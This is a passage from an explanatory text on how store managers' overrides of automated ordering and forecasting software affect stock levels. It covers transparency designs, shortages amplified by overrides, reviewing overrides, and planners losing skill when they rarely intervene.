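*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) tested three designs that showed users how a program reached its forecast, revealing parts such as trend and season to different degrees. Transparency reduced harmful changes. But when users could adjust those parts themselves, their changes varied widely and did more damage than under the other designs. Users were most satisfied with the design that showed them the least, so a firm shouldn't choose a design by asking staff which they prefer.

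This result complicates the lesson of the promotion example. A manager who enters "80 extra in week 4" gives the program one clear fact, but to adjust a trend line she has to understand how the program uses it.

### How overrides can spread a shortage

During a shortage, each manager may have a good local reason to order more. Suppose ten shops share a supplier already working at full capacity, and each manager adds 100 units to be safe. Deliveries then slow by almost a week, and any program that updates its lead time raises its own target too. The managers see later deliveries and larger recommendations, and both seem to confirm that they were right to worry.

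Human overrides can cause runs on scarce products even if the software's original orders were sensible. In the Chinese supermarket chain described earlier, the runs probably came from staff overrides rather than the ordering software. Some players in Sterman and Dogan's experiment hoarded even though nobody was competing with them for supply.

An order-up-to program partly undoes a one-off override by ordering less the following week, as in the promotion example. A manager who wants to keep the reserve has to override the program again, switch it off or raise the safety stock. Raising the safety stock is the most dangerous of these in a shortage, because it stays high until somebody remembers to lower it, leaving the shop with too much stock when supply recovers. A correction for a particular week, like the one for the promotion, expires automatically.

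Firms could give every such increase an end date and have one person review all the shops' overrides together. An extra 100 units looks harmless to one manager but not as part of a total of 1,000. At Zalando, a second manager similarly checks whether the total level of discounts fits each country's limits. Whoever reviews the stock overrides also needs to see the supplier's capacity, or the firm may refuse extra stock to shops that need it because lead times have doubled.

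### When people rarely intervene

When the program is usually right, planners get less practice at choosing orders themselves. A planner who chooses 200 orders a week learns from the results how a promotion normally sells or how late a supplier tends to be. After several years of approving the program's orders instead, she may lose this knowledge, and a new colleague may never acquire it. Both may then be unprepared when demand shifts for thousands of products at once, as in spring 2020, and the firm asks them to take over.

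Exception alerts can make overrides worse, because a planner who sees only unusual weeks loses her sense of how much sales normally vary. She also learns slowly whether her overrides help. If they beat the program 60% of the time, she needs about 100 of them before her record clearly differs from chance. At one override a week, that takes two years, and the products and the program may both change in that time.

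The field studies of overrides described here didn't measure whether planners' skills declined over time, so the size of this effect in stock planning is uncertain. Planners can practice with little effort and no risk to the shop, though. For a few products each week, a planner could write down her own order before seeing the program's, while the firm uses the program's order as usual. She could then compare both orders with later sales to see which was better. She could also replay past disruptions in a simulation. Baek and colleagues have published the game from their classroom experiment and suggest using it for teaching.
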